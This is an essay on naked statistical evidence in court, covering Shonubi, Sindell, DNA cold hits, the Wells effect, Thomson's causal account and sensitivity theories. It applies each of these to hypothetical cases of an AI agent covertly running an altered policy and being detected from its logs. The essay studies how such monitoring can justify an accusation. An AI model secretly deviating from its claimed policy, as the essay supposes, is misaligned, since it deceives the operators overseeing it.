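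Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself extrapolated from four balloons to 103. Newman first replied that Shonubi had never objected to that figure. Newman also said that the two estimates served different purposes, since Shonubi had stood trial only for the last trip, and that the balloons were at least evidence of Shonubi's own conduct.

This last distinction is close to the one between the Fleet Case and the Log Case, where the agent's own choices are the evidence. Newman also left open whether records of other people might help once a court has some specific evidence, which resembles combining a log with a prior from a survey of similar agents. But the appeals court had already refused to multiply the load from Shonubi's last trip by the number of his trips, because evidence of what he did on one trip was not specific evidence of what he did on the others. By that reasoning,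 a log of 100 choices from March would give little support to an accusation about April.

Shonubi is a limited precedent. Newman was interpreting federal sentencing rules that punished uncharged conduct as severely as if the defendant had been convicted of it, which seemed a reason to demand better evidence. According to Allen and Smiciklas, the same court in 2008 dismissed Shonubi's discussion of specific evidence as "merely dictum", meaning that it doesn't bind later courts.

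Other writers cite a Michigan case as an example of a court accepting a bare statistic. A sheet of ice slid off a passing truck and smashed the Kaminskys' windshield, and Joyce Kaminsky lost an eye. Witnesses could say only that the truck was yellow and had a Hertz logo. The parties agreed that Hertz owned about 90 percent of such trucks and the rest belonged to licensees, franchisees or buyers who had never painted over the logo. The trial judge thought any verdict against Hertz would be a guess. Holbrook (1979), in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp*, disagreed and sent the case back.

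Holbrook relied on the 90 percent figure only to say that the evidence could hardly be taken as showing that Hertz did not own the truck. Holbrook relied mainly on the logo, reasoning that a company that puts its name on vehicles must stand by the advertisement, so the logo creates a presumption of ownership that the company can rebut. Hertz, unlike the Kaminskys, also had the business records that could settle the matter. Finally, state law required heavy vehicles to display their owner's name, and the witnesses had seen only Hertz's.

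The 90 percent in Kaminsky measures how reliable the logo is, much as the 70 percent in Blue Bus measured how reliable the witness was. Kaminsky still relies partly on a group share, but it doesn't show that a company is liable whenever it owns 90 percent of the traffic. The court held only that a jury could hear the case, not that Hertz was liable.

### Where shares and averages have been enough

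In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a claimant recover from drug companies in proportion to their market shares. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't tell which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, but a company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the doses her mother took.

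This is the proportional remedy that courts usually refuse, and it avoids the step that seems objectionable in Blue Bus, which is finding that one particular company probably did it. It also suited the facts, since on Sindell's account all these companies had wrongfully sold the same dangerous drug, and the only open question was whose doses had reached her mother. In the Fleet Case, nine of the copies have done nothing wrong, so the Sindell decision is no reason to charge any one copy. It might support a claim against the operator, who answers for the whole fleet and could pay for 91 percent of some loss without anyone identifying the copy responsible.

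In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no record of that time, so the workers' expert filmed several hundred examples and calculated averages of about 18 and 21 minutes a day for different departments. Individual workers had surely taken more or less time. The US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a verdict of nearly three million dollars, because each worker could have used the same average in an individual suit. It mattered a great deal that Tyson should have kept the missing records. An operator that had a duty to log its agents' actions and failed to do so could expect a similar response if it objected that the evidence came from other copies of the agent.

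Allen and Smiciklas collect less famous examples. Federal mail fraud requires proof that somebody used the mail, and several courts have upheld convictions on evidence that an office normally sent such documents by mail. In one case, the witness conceded that staff might not have followed the practice every time. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that a defendant's heroin had been smuggled into the country because the vast majority of heroin in the United States was. This inference is hard to distinguish from one based only on the share of heroin that is smuggled. Allen and Smiciklas conclude that American law has no general aversion to statistics and that courts reject evidence because it is unreliable. They searched for decisions using phrases such as "mere probability is insufficient" and found none that objected to probability in general.

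They probably overstate this a little. The decisions don't establish a rule against bare statistics, but a concern for reliability doesn't explain all of them. In *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber* (1969), a mechanic hurt by an exploding tire could show that the defendant supplied some 75 to 80 percent of the tires at the store where he worked. The figure was not obviously unreliable, but the appeals court refused to let a jury decide the case on that probability because it thought that would be guesswork. Newman likewise rejected the records of the 117 couriers because they described the wrong people, not because they were inaccurate.

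### Convictions on a DNA match

Some courts let juries convict on DNA evidence alone, which is the strongest evidence against a general aversion to bare statistics. A Tennessee appeals court allowed this in *State v. Toomes* (2005). Allen and Smiciklas also cite a 2013 ruling by Maryland's highest court that DNA testimony was enough for a rational juror to identify an attacker beyond reasonable doubt, and a 2017 ruling by the Irish Supreme Court that upheld a conviction with no other evidence of identity. Some jurisdictions don't allow such convictions. Smith's theory of proof may count against some of them, and Smith concedes that the theory could require changes to the law.

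A cold hit is the hardest version, because the police have no reason to suspect the person until a database search produces the match. John Puckett's case is the usual example. Three decades after the 1972 murder of Diana Sylvester, a San Francisco nurse, investigators compared a degraded sample from the scene with about 338,000 profiles in California's database, and Puckett's matched. The jury heard that the chance of a random person matching was 1 in 1.1 million, and convicted him in 2008. The defence had wanted to tell the jury that a search of that size had about a one in three chance of producing a coincidental match, but the jury did not hear that figure.

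The one-in-three figure comes from dividing 338,000 by 1.1 million. The result, about 0.31, is actually the expected number of coincidental matches, and the chance of at least one is about 26 percent. An accuser who monitors many agents at once has to make the same calculation.

Neither figure is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Calculating that probability requires an estimate of how many other people could have committed the crime. If there were a million, all equally likely beforehand, an average of about 0.9 innocent people would match by chance in addition to the killer, and the match alone would make Puckett's guilt only a little more probable than not. The jury also had evidence of Puckett's later convictions for sexual assault. With a complete profile, the chance of a coincidental match can be less than one in many billions, and the size of the database hardly matters. Perhaps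 courts are comfortable with DNA because the chance of a coincidental match is usually this small, and not because DNA is a different kind of evidence from a market share.

### Judges on percentages

Senior judges still object to percentages much as Emery did. Niall grants that better mathematics would have cured the errors in Collins and Clark, and accepts DNA as powerful evidence. But a court's finding turns an uncertain allegation into a binding fact, and Niall thinks it can do that only if somebody has actually been persuaded. In Niall's view, liability based on population data might be defensible in its results but would "lack the normative force that the rule of law requires". Niall also says that attaching a number to "beyond reasonable doubt" would mean openly tolerating a certain percentage of wrongful convictions.

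The second point is close to what Shaviro called squeamishness, since courts that trust eyewitnesses also tolerate wrongful convictions. The first is more interesting, but it needs an explanation of why a population figure shouldn't persuade, and Niall's explanation mostly appeals to the human character of judging.

English judges have disagreed about whether a past event can be given a probability. In 2013 the Court of Appeal said that one cannot properly speak of a 25 percent chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not, and it endorsed that remark in 2018. This argument fails because even after a tossed coin has landed, anyone who has not seen the result should still give heads an even chance.

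Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, a reply by a statistician and a High Court judge, describe one of Mostyn's cases, which shows that a judge might want the numbers because they can protect the accused. Somebody had reported that a seriously ill child's oxygen supply was off. Either the report was mistaken, or a student nurse had turned the supply off by accident, or the mother had done it deliberately. Counsel wanted the judge to decide first whether it had been off at all, and then who was responsible. Mostyn supposed that there was a 55 percent probability that it was off and that, if it was, there was a 60 percent probability that the nurse had done it and a 40 percent probability that the mother had. Treating the first answer as certain would lead to a finding against the nurse. But the probability that she had done it was 0.55 × 0.60, or 33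 percent, which was lower than the 45 percent probability that the report was mistaken. If the 60 and 40 were swapped, a judge following the same procedure would have found that the mother had deliberately cut off her child's oxygen, although the probability of that was only 33 percent.

### What people do with invented cases

The courts' record is mixed partly because real cases are messy. Experimenters can fix the probability and vary only the kind of evidence, as the psychologist Gary Wells did in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). Students and experienced trial judges read versions of a case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog and she could not tell which of two companies owned the bus. In one version, the defendant ran 80 percent of the buses on the road. In another, a witness whose identifications were right 80 percent of the time said that the bus was the defendant's.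 In both versions, people put the probability that the defendant's bus had killed the dog at around 80 percent, but they were far more willing to find the company liable based on the witness's testimony. Researchers now call this the Wells effect.

This result seems to rule out one simple explanation, that people misjudge the probability when it comes from a statistic. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, doubt that it does, because people who read "80 percent" and then write down 80 percent may just be repeating what the story told them, whatever they privately believe.

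Another of Wells's comparisons bears more directly on logs. An expert testified that tire tracks at the scene matched 80 percent of the defendant's buses and only 20 percent of the other company's. Unlike a market share, the tracks came from the bus that killed the dog, and their likelihood ratio is 4. Most people still would not find the defendant liable, but many more would when the expert added that the match led him to believe the defendant's bus was responsible. Wells's explanation was that people want evidence that would have to be mistaken if the defendant were not responsible. If the other company's bus killed the dog, the expert's belief is false, but the tracks still match 80 percent of the defendant's buses.

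Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, found the same reluctance but attributed it to how easily people can imagine that somebody else was responsible. If a company runs 80 percent of the buses, people can easily imagine that the bus was one of the other 20 percent, whereas to doubt a witness they have to imagine how she came to be wrong.

In related experiments on knowledge, Friedman and Turri (2015), in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, asked people about characters whose beliefs were true. People were less willing to say that a character knew something when the belief rested on probabilities than when it rested on perception or testimony. They seemed to distrust conclusions about an individual drawn from the population it belongs to, and they were more willing to credit knowledge when the probability was specific to the case.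 Their reluctance wasn't because they thought the belief unjustified, or because it might have been wrong. As in the lottery survey by Ebert, Smith and Durbach, people's judgments of justification differed from their judgments of knowledge.

Steele and Colyvan mainly object to the stories themselves. Readers of Blue Bus have to accept a traffic share without asking how anybody measured it or whether it holds at that time of day, and then decide the case without looking at a bus timetable, which would be easy to check. If they refuse to award damages, they may be rejecting the story's assumptions. The paired witness story is also flawed, because it mentions blue buses more prominently than red ones and because people may favour visual evidence. Allen and Smiciklas add that the meaning of a "70 percent reliable" witness is unclear. It could mean that she gets three in ten of all her statements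 wrong, or that she got three in ten wrong when somebody tested her on a series of buses.

Steele and Colyvan think that Prisoners mixes two issues. It would be unfair to convict one man when the evidence against the other 99 is exactly the same, and readers may be reacting to that. They think the proper test is whether a court could convict all 100, and they report no strong intuition against it. Others object to convicting everyone. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (Nunn, 2015) points out that if the organizers in Gatecrasher sued everybody, at least one of the first 502 verdicts would certainly be wrong, and argues that this makes even the first suit unfair. In the Fleet Case, an error would be certain by the 92nd charge. Some American courts have held that prosecutors may not obtain convictions on contradictory theories of the same crime, but no court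 seems to have extended this rule to statistics as Nunn proposes.

Steele and Colyvan's own explanation is that people reasonably doubt the statistical model behind the number. That would explain Smith v. Rapid Transit and Collins quite well. It explains the tire-track result less well, because people had as much reason to doubt the figures after the expert announced his belief as before.

### From reluctance to justification

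The judges and the experimental subjects may not be reacting to the same thing, even though they seem to agree. The judges in Day and Smith had almost no data, the data in Collins were invented, and the judges in Shonubi were guarding against punishment without a trial, whereas Wells's subjects had a reliable figure and no other evidence. The two groups also aren't independent, because psychologists took their stories from the law reviews, which had adapted them from the cases.

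The experiments do provide some evidence against legal probabilism as a description of how people judge liability. If people held a defendant liable whenever the probability of the claim passed a threshold, they should have reached similar verdicts on two kinds of evidence that they thought made the claim equally probable. A legal system also has some reason to care whether most people would find its verdicts unacceptable, even if those people are mistaken.

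The tire-track case suggests that people's reluctance to rely on statistics alone is sometimes mistaken. The expert based his belief wholly on the match, which everybody had already heard about, so stating it added no information about the bus, yet it changed their verdicts. If the reluctance disappears when an expert restates the same statistic as an opinion, it is a poor guide to what the statistic lacks. A defender of the reluctance could answer that people assumed the expert knew more than he had said, which would be sensible in a real court. But then they based their verdicts on evidence that the story didn't contain.

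The same could easily happen with an AI agent. People might refuse to find against it when told that 22 picks of supplier B are 96 times as probable under the alternative policy, then change their minds when an analyst who had seen only the same log said that, in her opinion, the agent had deviated. Her opinion would add no evidence to the log, so it shouldn't change whether the log is enough to find against the agent.

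## Evidence caused by the wrong it is meant to prove

A witness usually remembers a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but a bus company's market share is the same whichever bus hits a pedestrian. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, built an account of individualized evidence on this difference, arguing that bare statistics lack a suitable causal link to the wrong.

### Cabs and shotgun pellets

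In Smith v. Red Cab, Thomson's version of Blue Bus, a taxi weaving across the road late at night forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. She can see that it is a cab but not its colour. Red Cab, whose cabs are all red, runs six of every ten cabs in town that night, and Green Cab runs the rest, so the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is 60 percent.

The criminal counterpart is People v. Tice. Tice and Simonson both want Summers dead, and each follows him on a hunting trip without knowing about the other. Tice fires 95 pellets at him and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose gun it came from. The prosecutor charges Tice with murder because there is a 95 percent probability that he fired the fatal pellet. Unlike Red Cab, which may be blameless, Tice certainly tried to kill someone. But the law punishes murder more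 heavily than attempted murder, so Thomson thinks the prosecutor still has to prove that Tice fired that pellet.

Thomson suspected that both cases seem inadequate to people because they lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the defendant's having done the harm. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him. Thomson called this backward-looking evidence, because it points back to its cause. Forward-looking evidence is a cause of the harm. For example, Red Cab might have given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, which would help explain why one of its cabs was weaving. The evidence and the harm can also have a common cause. Suppose a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on, shortly after the accident, and its driver was plainly drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

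In each example, the causal link depends on something that distinguishes Red Cab from Green Cab. Mrs. Smith's belief that she saw a cab is backward-looking evidence, but only that the vehicle was a cab. If the cab was red, then a red cab caused her belief, but its color did not help make it look like a cab.

Thomson also considers a killer whom a witness describes as one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall. One man in ten million fits this description, so in a world of a billion men about 100 do, and the probability that a defendant called Mullins, who fits, is the killer is only 1 percent. If the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, as Mullins does, and almost certainly nobody else alive has one, Thomson thinks the description is individualized evidence against Mullins, because there are no other candidates to distinguish him from. The same reasoning would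 explain why a full DNA profile seems to be about the defendant, while a partial profile that several people might share seems less so.

### Numbers that have causes

Thomson thought that statistics can be individualized evidence. In her example, a job applicant says that an organization rejected him because of his race, and he shows that the racial composition of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. If the organization intends to discriminate, that intention would explain both the composition of the workforce and his rejection. The figures are therefore evidence about this employer, even though they are only proportions.

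The Log Case is very similar. The accuser compares the agent's choices with what we would expect from the claimed policy, much as the applicant compares the workforce with the local population, and in both cases the suspected cause lies within the accused party. Whatever policy the agent was running produced its 100 choices. If it was running the alternative policy, then that policy's stronger preference for supplier B, which distinguishes it from the claimed policy, helped to produce the 22 picks. The log therefore passes the first step of Thomson's test. Some other things in a log would not pass, for example the timestamps on the orders if both policies place orders at the same times. An altered agent would still cause those timestamps, but they would be no more evidence of alteration than Mrs. Smith's belief is evidence of redness.

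In the Fleet Case, the accuser's only evidence is the share of copies that were altered, and the accused copy's policy did not produce that share. At most, it added one to the count, and the count would have been 91 whichever nine copies were unaltered. The accusation therefore fails the test, even though it has the same 91 percent probability as the one in the Log Case.

Using a prior from a survey of similar agents need not undermine the log as evidence. Thomson accepts that confidence in a causal explanation may rest on statistics. The more often things that aren't red look red to a witness in similar conditions, the less confident a court should be that something looked red to him because it was red. Similarly, the survey affects how confident the accuser should be that an altered policy explains the log.

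### What a cause adds to a probability

The causal link must matter for some reason other than raising the probability, since 60 percent is already more than a civil claim needs. Thomson looked for that reason in the difference between knowledge and a well-founded guess. She agreed with most people that nobody can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. But suppose the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket before the draw, and Alice concludes from this that Bertha will lose. If Bertha loses for that reason, Alice has a much better claim to have known she would. The fact Alice relied on caused the loss and so, in Thomson's word, guaranteed it. An effect can also guarantee its cause. A man's impression of seeing a chicken guarantees that a chicken is there if he would not have had the impression without one in front of him.

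A verdict resembles a claim to know something, because other people will act on it. If jurors convict on the toss of a coin, they treat the defendant unjustly even if he is guilty. Jurors who convict Tice on the pellet count have a good reason to think him guilty, but Thomson says they would still be right only by luck. Supporters of individualized evidence want a guarantee instead. The standard of proof then sets how sure the jury must be that it has one. In a civil case, the jury must think it more probable than not that the facts before it guarantee liability. Thomson offered this as a diagnosis of what these supporters feel, and expressed no more than "considerable sympathy" with them.

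### A compliant agent could have left the same log

It is less clear that the log contains a guarantee. A compliant agent's choices have a cause too, and the claimed policy produces 22 picks of B through ordinary sampling in about one log in 5,000. The alternative policy produces exactly 22 picks in about one log in 50, so neither policy made this result likely.

A possible cause is not enough to support an accusation. An altered agent could have picked B 12 times, partly because of its preference for B, but a log with 12 picks favours the claimed policy by more than 7,000 to 1. Thomson's account can deal with this if it has two stages. First, the log is the right kind of evidence because the alleged deviation would explain it. Second, the standard of proof sets how sure the accuser must be that the deviation does explain it. Whichever policy was in force produced the log, so the probability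 that the alternative policy produced it is the probability that the agent deviated, which is 91 percent. The Fleet Case has the same probability, but no record that the copy's deviation could have produced.

The idea of a guarantee is harder to preserve. If it means that the log could not have come about without the deviation, then a log provides one only if the agent did something that its claimed policy never does. Even 300 picks of B in 1,000 choices would leave a tiny chance that the agent was compliant. This standard seems far too strict, and Thomson warned that excluding luck at every stage implies that nobody knows anything. A weaker guarantee might require only that the deviation produced the log and that a compliant agent would very probably not have produced it. The log meets this condition if the agent deviated. But "very probably" is a matter of degree, and Thomson wanted the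 guarantee to add something other than probability.

### Can a market share be a cause?

*The Trouble with Statistical Evidence* (Schmalbeck, 1986), a law professor's reply in the same journal issue, objected that market share can pass the test if it is worded suitably. The fact that Red Cab ran most of the taxis would "causally explain" why the cab was one of its own, just as the drunken party would. Schmalbeck argued that the party matters only because it makes it more likely that an erratic driver worked for Red Cab. If Green Cab had held the party instead, a court would want to know how many drunk drivers each company had on the road, and both the party and the companies' sizes would help answer that. He concluded that "individualized" evidence is simply relevant evidence.

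Mike Redmayne made a similar objection in 2008. The paper *Proof Paradoxes* answers that accident rates do not follow from ownership rates. It adds that a genuine causal link must meet a stricter condition of reproducibility, which it takes from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation.

Schmalbeck's rewording poses little problem for backward-looking evidence. The count of cabs would have been the same whichever cab hit Mrs. Smith, but the witness's impression came from the cab that did. Forward-looking evidence is more vulnerable. Suppose the operator in the Fleet Case installed the altered policy on 91 copies chosen by lot, then lost the list. If the accused copy is altered, the installation caused the alteration, so the accuser now has forward-looking evidence. Yet the accusation seems no fairer than before. Thomson could answer that this isn't an "appropriate" cause, but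 her examples don't settle what makes a cause appropriate.

Schmalbeck explains the unease about Red Cab by arguing that nobody should have much confidence in the 60 percent. Suppose Red Cab has 600 cabs and Green Cab 400, but the accident happened during Red Cab's shift change, when half of its cabs and 80 percent of Green Cab's were on the road. Red Cab then had 300 of the 620 cabs on the road, or 48 percent. He has a similar doubt about Tice. Shotgun pellets travel in a cluster, so a victim hit by one pellet was perhaps more likely to have been in the path of the five than of the 95. These are good objections to the examples, but they don't explain what is wrong in the Fleet Case, where everyone agrees on the number. They apply more easily to the Log Case, where the accuser may be wrong about the claimed policy's probabilities.

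### Causes the court can't see, and wrongs that never happened

Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, reads Thomson as saying that evidence is individualized if the wrong caused it. This reading is narrower than Thomson's text, because it leaves out forward-looking and common-cause evidence, including the hiring statistics. He describes a case in which the evidence passes even this narrower test. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people in the ticket queue see her and follow. The organizers count 1,000 people in the seats but only 300 paid admissions, pick Hannah at random and sue her. Her gatecrashing caused the statistic, but the case against her seems no better than the case against anyone else.

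A fairly good reply to this is that the court does not know Hannah started it. On Thomson's full account, jurors need some reason to believe that their evidence guarantees liability, and these jurors have none. If they learned that the others had copied Hannah, they would hardly need the count. Similarly, if the accused copy in the Fleet Case had spread its altered policy to the other 90, this would help the accuser only if somebody found out.

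Blome-Tillmann and Smith also object that courts can make blameless mistakes. Suppose a witness falsely blames a bus company, nobody has reason to doubt her, and the court finds against the company. The finding is wrong, but the court acted acceptably on the evidence it had. Yet if evidence is individualized only when the wrong actually caused it, the court had no individualized evidence, because the company did nothing wrong that could have caused the testimony. The same 22 picks of B would then be individualized evidence against an agent that deviated but not against one that complied, so the accuser would have to settle whether the agent deviated before knowing what kind of evidence the log was.

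Thomson's discussion of knowledge suggests an answer. In her example, someone puts cold chicken in the icebox in the morning and later says she knows it is there, but burglars have eaten it. Thomson thinks the claim was acceptable although false, but that the speaker would have needed to check more carefully if her listener had more to lose. Likewise, a court could act acceptably if it had good reason to believe there was a guarantee, even if there was none.

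Another of Schmalbeck's examples shows a problem with this answer. A witness thinks the cab was red, but she saw it on a stormy night under mercury vapour lamps that distort colours. He asks whether a verdict based on her word would be right by anything more than luck. Thomson can say that it would be, if the cab looked red because it was red. But the jury has only a probability that this is so. Thomson then needs to explain why a 60 percent probability of having a guarantee justifies a verdict when a 60 percent probability of liability does not, and her paper doesn't really do so. Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge, individualised evidence and luck*, argues that no single causal condition borrowed from theories of knowledge can define individualized evidence.

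Courts don't always seem to require a causal link of Thomson's kind either. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, discusses lawsuits over harmful drugs and chemicals. In a 1997 case, the Texas Supreme Court imagined a disease that 6 in 1,000 people get without taking a certain drug. If more than 12 in 1,000 users of the drug get the disease, the drug may be the more probable cause of any one user's illness. The claimant's doctor then rules out other plausible causes. Sridharan argues that this evidence fails Thomson's test, because no distinctive feature of the defendant's product helped produce it and the doctor would have given the same testimony if some rare alternative had caused the illness. If the claim is true, the product did cause the illness, so the evidence is somewhat better than a market share. The log is better still in this respect, because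 a compliant agent would very rarely have left the same record.

### Picking at random

In the rodeo cases, the organizers pick a defendant at random from the crowd. *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* proposes that random picking distinguishes bare statistical evidence from individual evidence, and that the structure of the usual examples partly hides this. In Blue Bus, people presumably reach the 80 percent by treating the bus as a random draw from the buses in town, although nobody picks the defendant at random. The proposal fits the Fleet Case well, since 91 percent is the chance of getting an altered copy by picking one of the 100 at random.

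An agent with a stochastic policy picks its own actions at random, so the proposal has to specify which random choices make evidence merely statistical. If any random choice did, no log of such an agent's choices could count as individualized evidence, even one showing that it picked B 90 times out of 100. More plausibly, the defect arises when a probability applies to the accused only as a random member of some group. The ratio of 96 doesn't depend on treating the agent that way, though a prior taken from a survey does.

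Random selection of the accused can also be harmless. An operator might draw one copy by lot for an audit, read its log and find 22 picks of B. The log still records what that copy did, even though the copy was chosen by lot. Conversely, the accuser in the Fleet Case might choose a copy because its owner is rich. That choice is not random, but the evidence is no better. "Random" would therefore have to mean something like "for no reason that bears on guilt", which is close to saying that the accuser has no individualized evidence.

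Steele and Colyvan's complaint about singling out one prisoner is a separate matter, because it can apply even when the evidence is excellent. In Mortini's example, a parking inspector knows that every car in a row is illegally parked but fines only one owner.

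## Whether an innocent party would have been accused anyway

Enoch and colleagues ask, without appealing to causes, whether the court would still have found against the accused if the accused had been innocent. A court relying on market share would have, because the company would have owned just as many buses if somebody else's bus had hit the pedestrian. The court probably would not have if it had relied on a decent eyewitness.

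Enoch and colleagues borrow this condition, called sensitivity, from the theory of knowledge, where Robert Nozick used it in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, not that all knowledge is sensitive.

### The nearest worlds

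"Had it been false" introduces a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. To judge what would have happened if your lottery ticket had won, you consider the worlds where it won that are otherwise as similar as possible to ours. The odds are the same in those worlds, so you would still believe you had lost if you relied on them. You would not believe this if you relied on the newspaper, because you would read your own numbers there.

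The condition says "most probably" to allow for misprints. A world in which you won and the newspaper got it wrong is improbable, but it may be just as close to ours as one in which the newspaper got it right. If the condition required you to be right in all of the nearest worlds, the newspaper would fail it, as the odds do. Leitgeb, in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, defends an account that leaves room for the looser reading, because it allows a counterfactual to be true despite some exceptions, as long as they are not too widespread.

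The 70 percent witness passes this test, but not comfortably. Suppose the blue and red companies run equal numbers of buses and she names the right company 70 percent of the time. If the bus had been red, there would still have been a 30 percent chance that she called it blue. It also matters how she comes to be right. In a town where 70 percent of the buses are blue, a witness who calls every bus blue is also right 70 percent of the time, but a verdict based on her word is as insensitive as one based on market share.

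### The two AI accusations

If the accused copy in the Fleet Case had been compliant, the accuser would have had no further evidence and would certainly have charged it. The evidence would have changed slightly, because 90 copies would have been altered instead of 91. Blome-Tillmann makes this point about the rodeo, where one more honest spectator would have raised the number of paid admissions from 300 to 301. He therefore applies the condition to the court's belief, not to the evidence, because the court would have believed the same thing with 301.

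In the Log Case, a compliant agent would most probably not have been accused, since at a threshold of 20 the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent with continuous monitoring and about 0.08 percent with a single check after 100 choices. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes between two accusations that are both 91 percent probable, without requiring a decision about what makes a cause appropriate.

Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, count among their view's advantages that it explains why courts accept DNA cold hits more readily than other bare statistical evidence. If someone else had left the stain, the suspect's profile would very probably not have matched it.

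But the sensitivity condition ignores how many people the police searched. If John Puckett was innocent, his profile was just as unlikely to match in a database of ten profiles as in one of 338,000. The condition also ignores how many agents an accuser watches, though watching more agents leads to more false accusations, and it ignores the prior, though the probability of deviation depends on it. Sensitivity can therefore be at most one requirement among several. Enoch and Spectre agree, and say they know of nobody who thinks it is sufficient for knowledge.

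### A false-alarm rate is not quite the same thing

A low false-alarm rate and sensitivity both concern what happens to the innocent, but the rate is an average over all the compliant agents a procedure might test, whereas sensitivity is about whether one agent, on one occasion, would have escaped accusation had it complied. If an accuser knows nothing else about the case, a low rate is still a good reason to think that it would have.

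Suppose an accuser ignores the logs, rolls a thousand-sided die for each agent and accuses those for which it shows a 1. The false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, almost as low as that of the single look after 100 choices. Yet every accusation is insensitive, because the die would have fallen the same way if the agent had complied. A false-alarm rate means little without the detection rate for comparison. The die catches only 0.1 percent of deviating agents, whereas the single look catches about 98 percent of those on the alternative policy.

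The two can also differ when something unusual is true of the particular case. Smith imagines a witness who sees a blue bus and truthfully says so, but who has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Similarly, suppose a rival of supplier B has broken into the logging system and will add false purchases from B if the agent makes fewer than 21. The agent deviates and makes 22, so the rival does nothing. The log is genuine and the accusation is true, but a compliant agent would have faced the same accusation.

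Someone could fairly reply that the accuser miscalculated the rate, since the rival was part of the process that produced the log. But then the rate depends on how narrowly we describe the procedure. The test rarely accuses a compliant agent across all logging systems, but it always does so in systems that this rival has broken into. Blome-Tillmann notes the same difficulty for versions of sensitivity that refer to the method the court used to form its belief.

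*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* distinguishes what should govern the design of a legal system from what should guide a conscientious fact-finder in a single case. A designer needs figures like the false-alarm rate, because an operator can decide in advance how many compliant agents it is willing to accuse and set the threshold accordingly. Someone judging a single accusation wants to know whether this agent complied, and the rate doesn't settle that.

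### When the accusation is false

Blome-Tillmann and Smith also object that requiring verdicts to be sensitive would rule out blameless mistakes, in which a court meets the standard of proof but is still wrong, because no false belief can be sensitive. If the accused is innocent, the nearest world in which they are innocent is the actual one, where the court found against them. Smith argues that adding "most probably" does not help, because no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself.

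The same logs would then count differently against an agent that deviated and one that complied, as with Thomson's causal test. Smith thinks there is something "almost viscerally bad" about two courts reaching different verdicts on equivalent evidence, which seems right.

Enoch and Spectre accept that only true beliefs can be sensitive. Enoch and colleagues had already answered the objection in a footnote. They say that bad evidence can fail the sensitivity condition, and that discrediting a witness often means showing that the testimony fails it. Their main point is that even good statistical evidence fails it. This would distinguish the two kinds of evidence by how each performs at its best, although Smith thinks the idea needs more development.

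In *The sensitivity of legal proof*, Melchior (2024) proposes another solution. He treats a trial as a way of checking whether something is true, and requires the method of checking to be sensitive, rather than the resulting belief. A method is sensitive if it would not indicate guilt were the defendant innocent. This can be true of a witness before anyone has questioned her, so a method can be sensitive without the defendant being guilty.

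This only partly works. Melchior concedes that a sensitive method cannot falsely indicate guilt, so if a court convicts an innocent person, its method was not sensitive, and a faultless mistake is still impossible. But he also says that sensitivity can come in degrees, depending on how many of the nearby worlds the method gets right. If getting most of them right is enough, a sensitive method can still be wrong on a particular occasion. For an agent's log, that brings us back to something very like a false-alarm rate. I think an accuser should want this version, because a method's sensitivity then doesn't change when the accusation turns out to be false.

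Smith's other objection is that a court can't tell from its evidence whether that evidence is sensitive. In the Log Case, the accusation is almost certainly sensitive if the agent deviated and certainly not sensitive if it complied. So the probability that the accusation is sensitive is just under 91 percent, almost the same as the probability that it is true. The false-alarm rate avoids this problem because anyone who knows the claimed policy can calculate it without deciding whether this agent deviated.

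Insensitive evidence is easier to recognize than sensitive evidence. We do not need to know whether the copy in the Fleet Case was altered to see that the accuser would have charged it either way. This suggests that sensitivity is more useful for finding fault with a kind of evidence than for deciding when there is enough of it.

That is close to how its defenders use sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues use it to explain why people are suspicious of statistical evidence, but they deny that it justifies the law in sharing that suspicion. They ask you to choose between two criminal justice systems for your children to live under. One convicts only on epistemically respectable evidence, such as sensitive evidence, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think you should obviously choose the second. They instead justify the law's suspicion by appealing to people's incentives to obey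 the law.

### The looted television again

Statistical evidence can also pass the test. Smith returns to the looted televisions and supposes that Joe did steal his, but only on impulse when he saw the looting. If he had not stolen it, he would have gone home without a television and nobody would have arrested him. A verdict against him is therefore sensitive, but the evidence is no better than before. In Blome-Tillmann's version, Sarah is on her way to watch a football match in the pub when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. If she had not climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have taken her to court.

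Enoch and Spectre reply that these examples change too much. A court already trying a defendant doesn't need to know what would have happened without a trial. It should hold fixed that the crime and the trial took place, keep everything else much as it was, and suppose only that this defendant was innocent. They also argue, independently of the counterexamples, that statistical evidence seems equally suspicious whether a crime is common or rare, so the test shouldn't depend on whether anyone else would have committed it. On this reading, we should imagine that Joe was the one customer who paid, and the court would still have convicted him.

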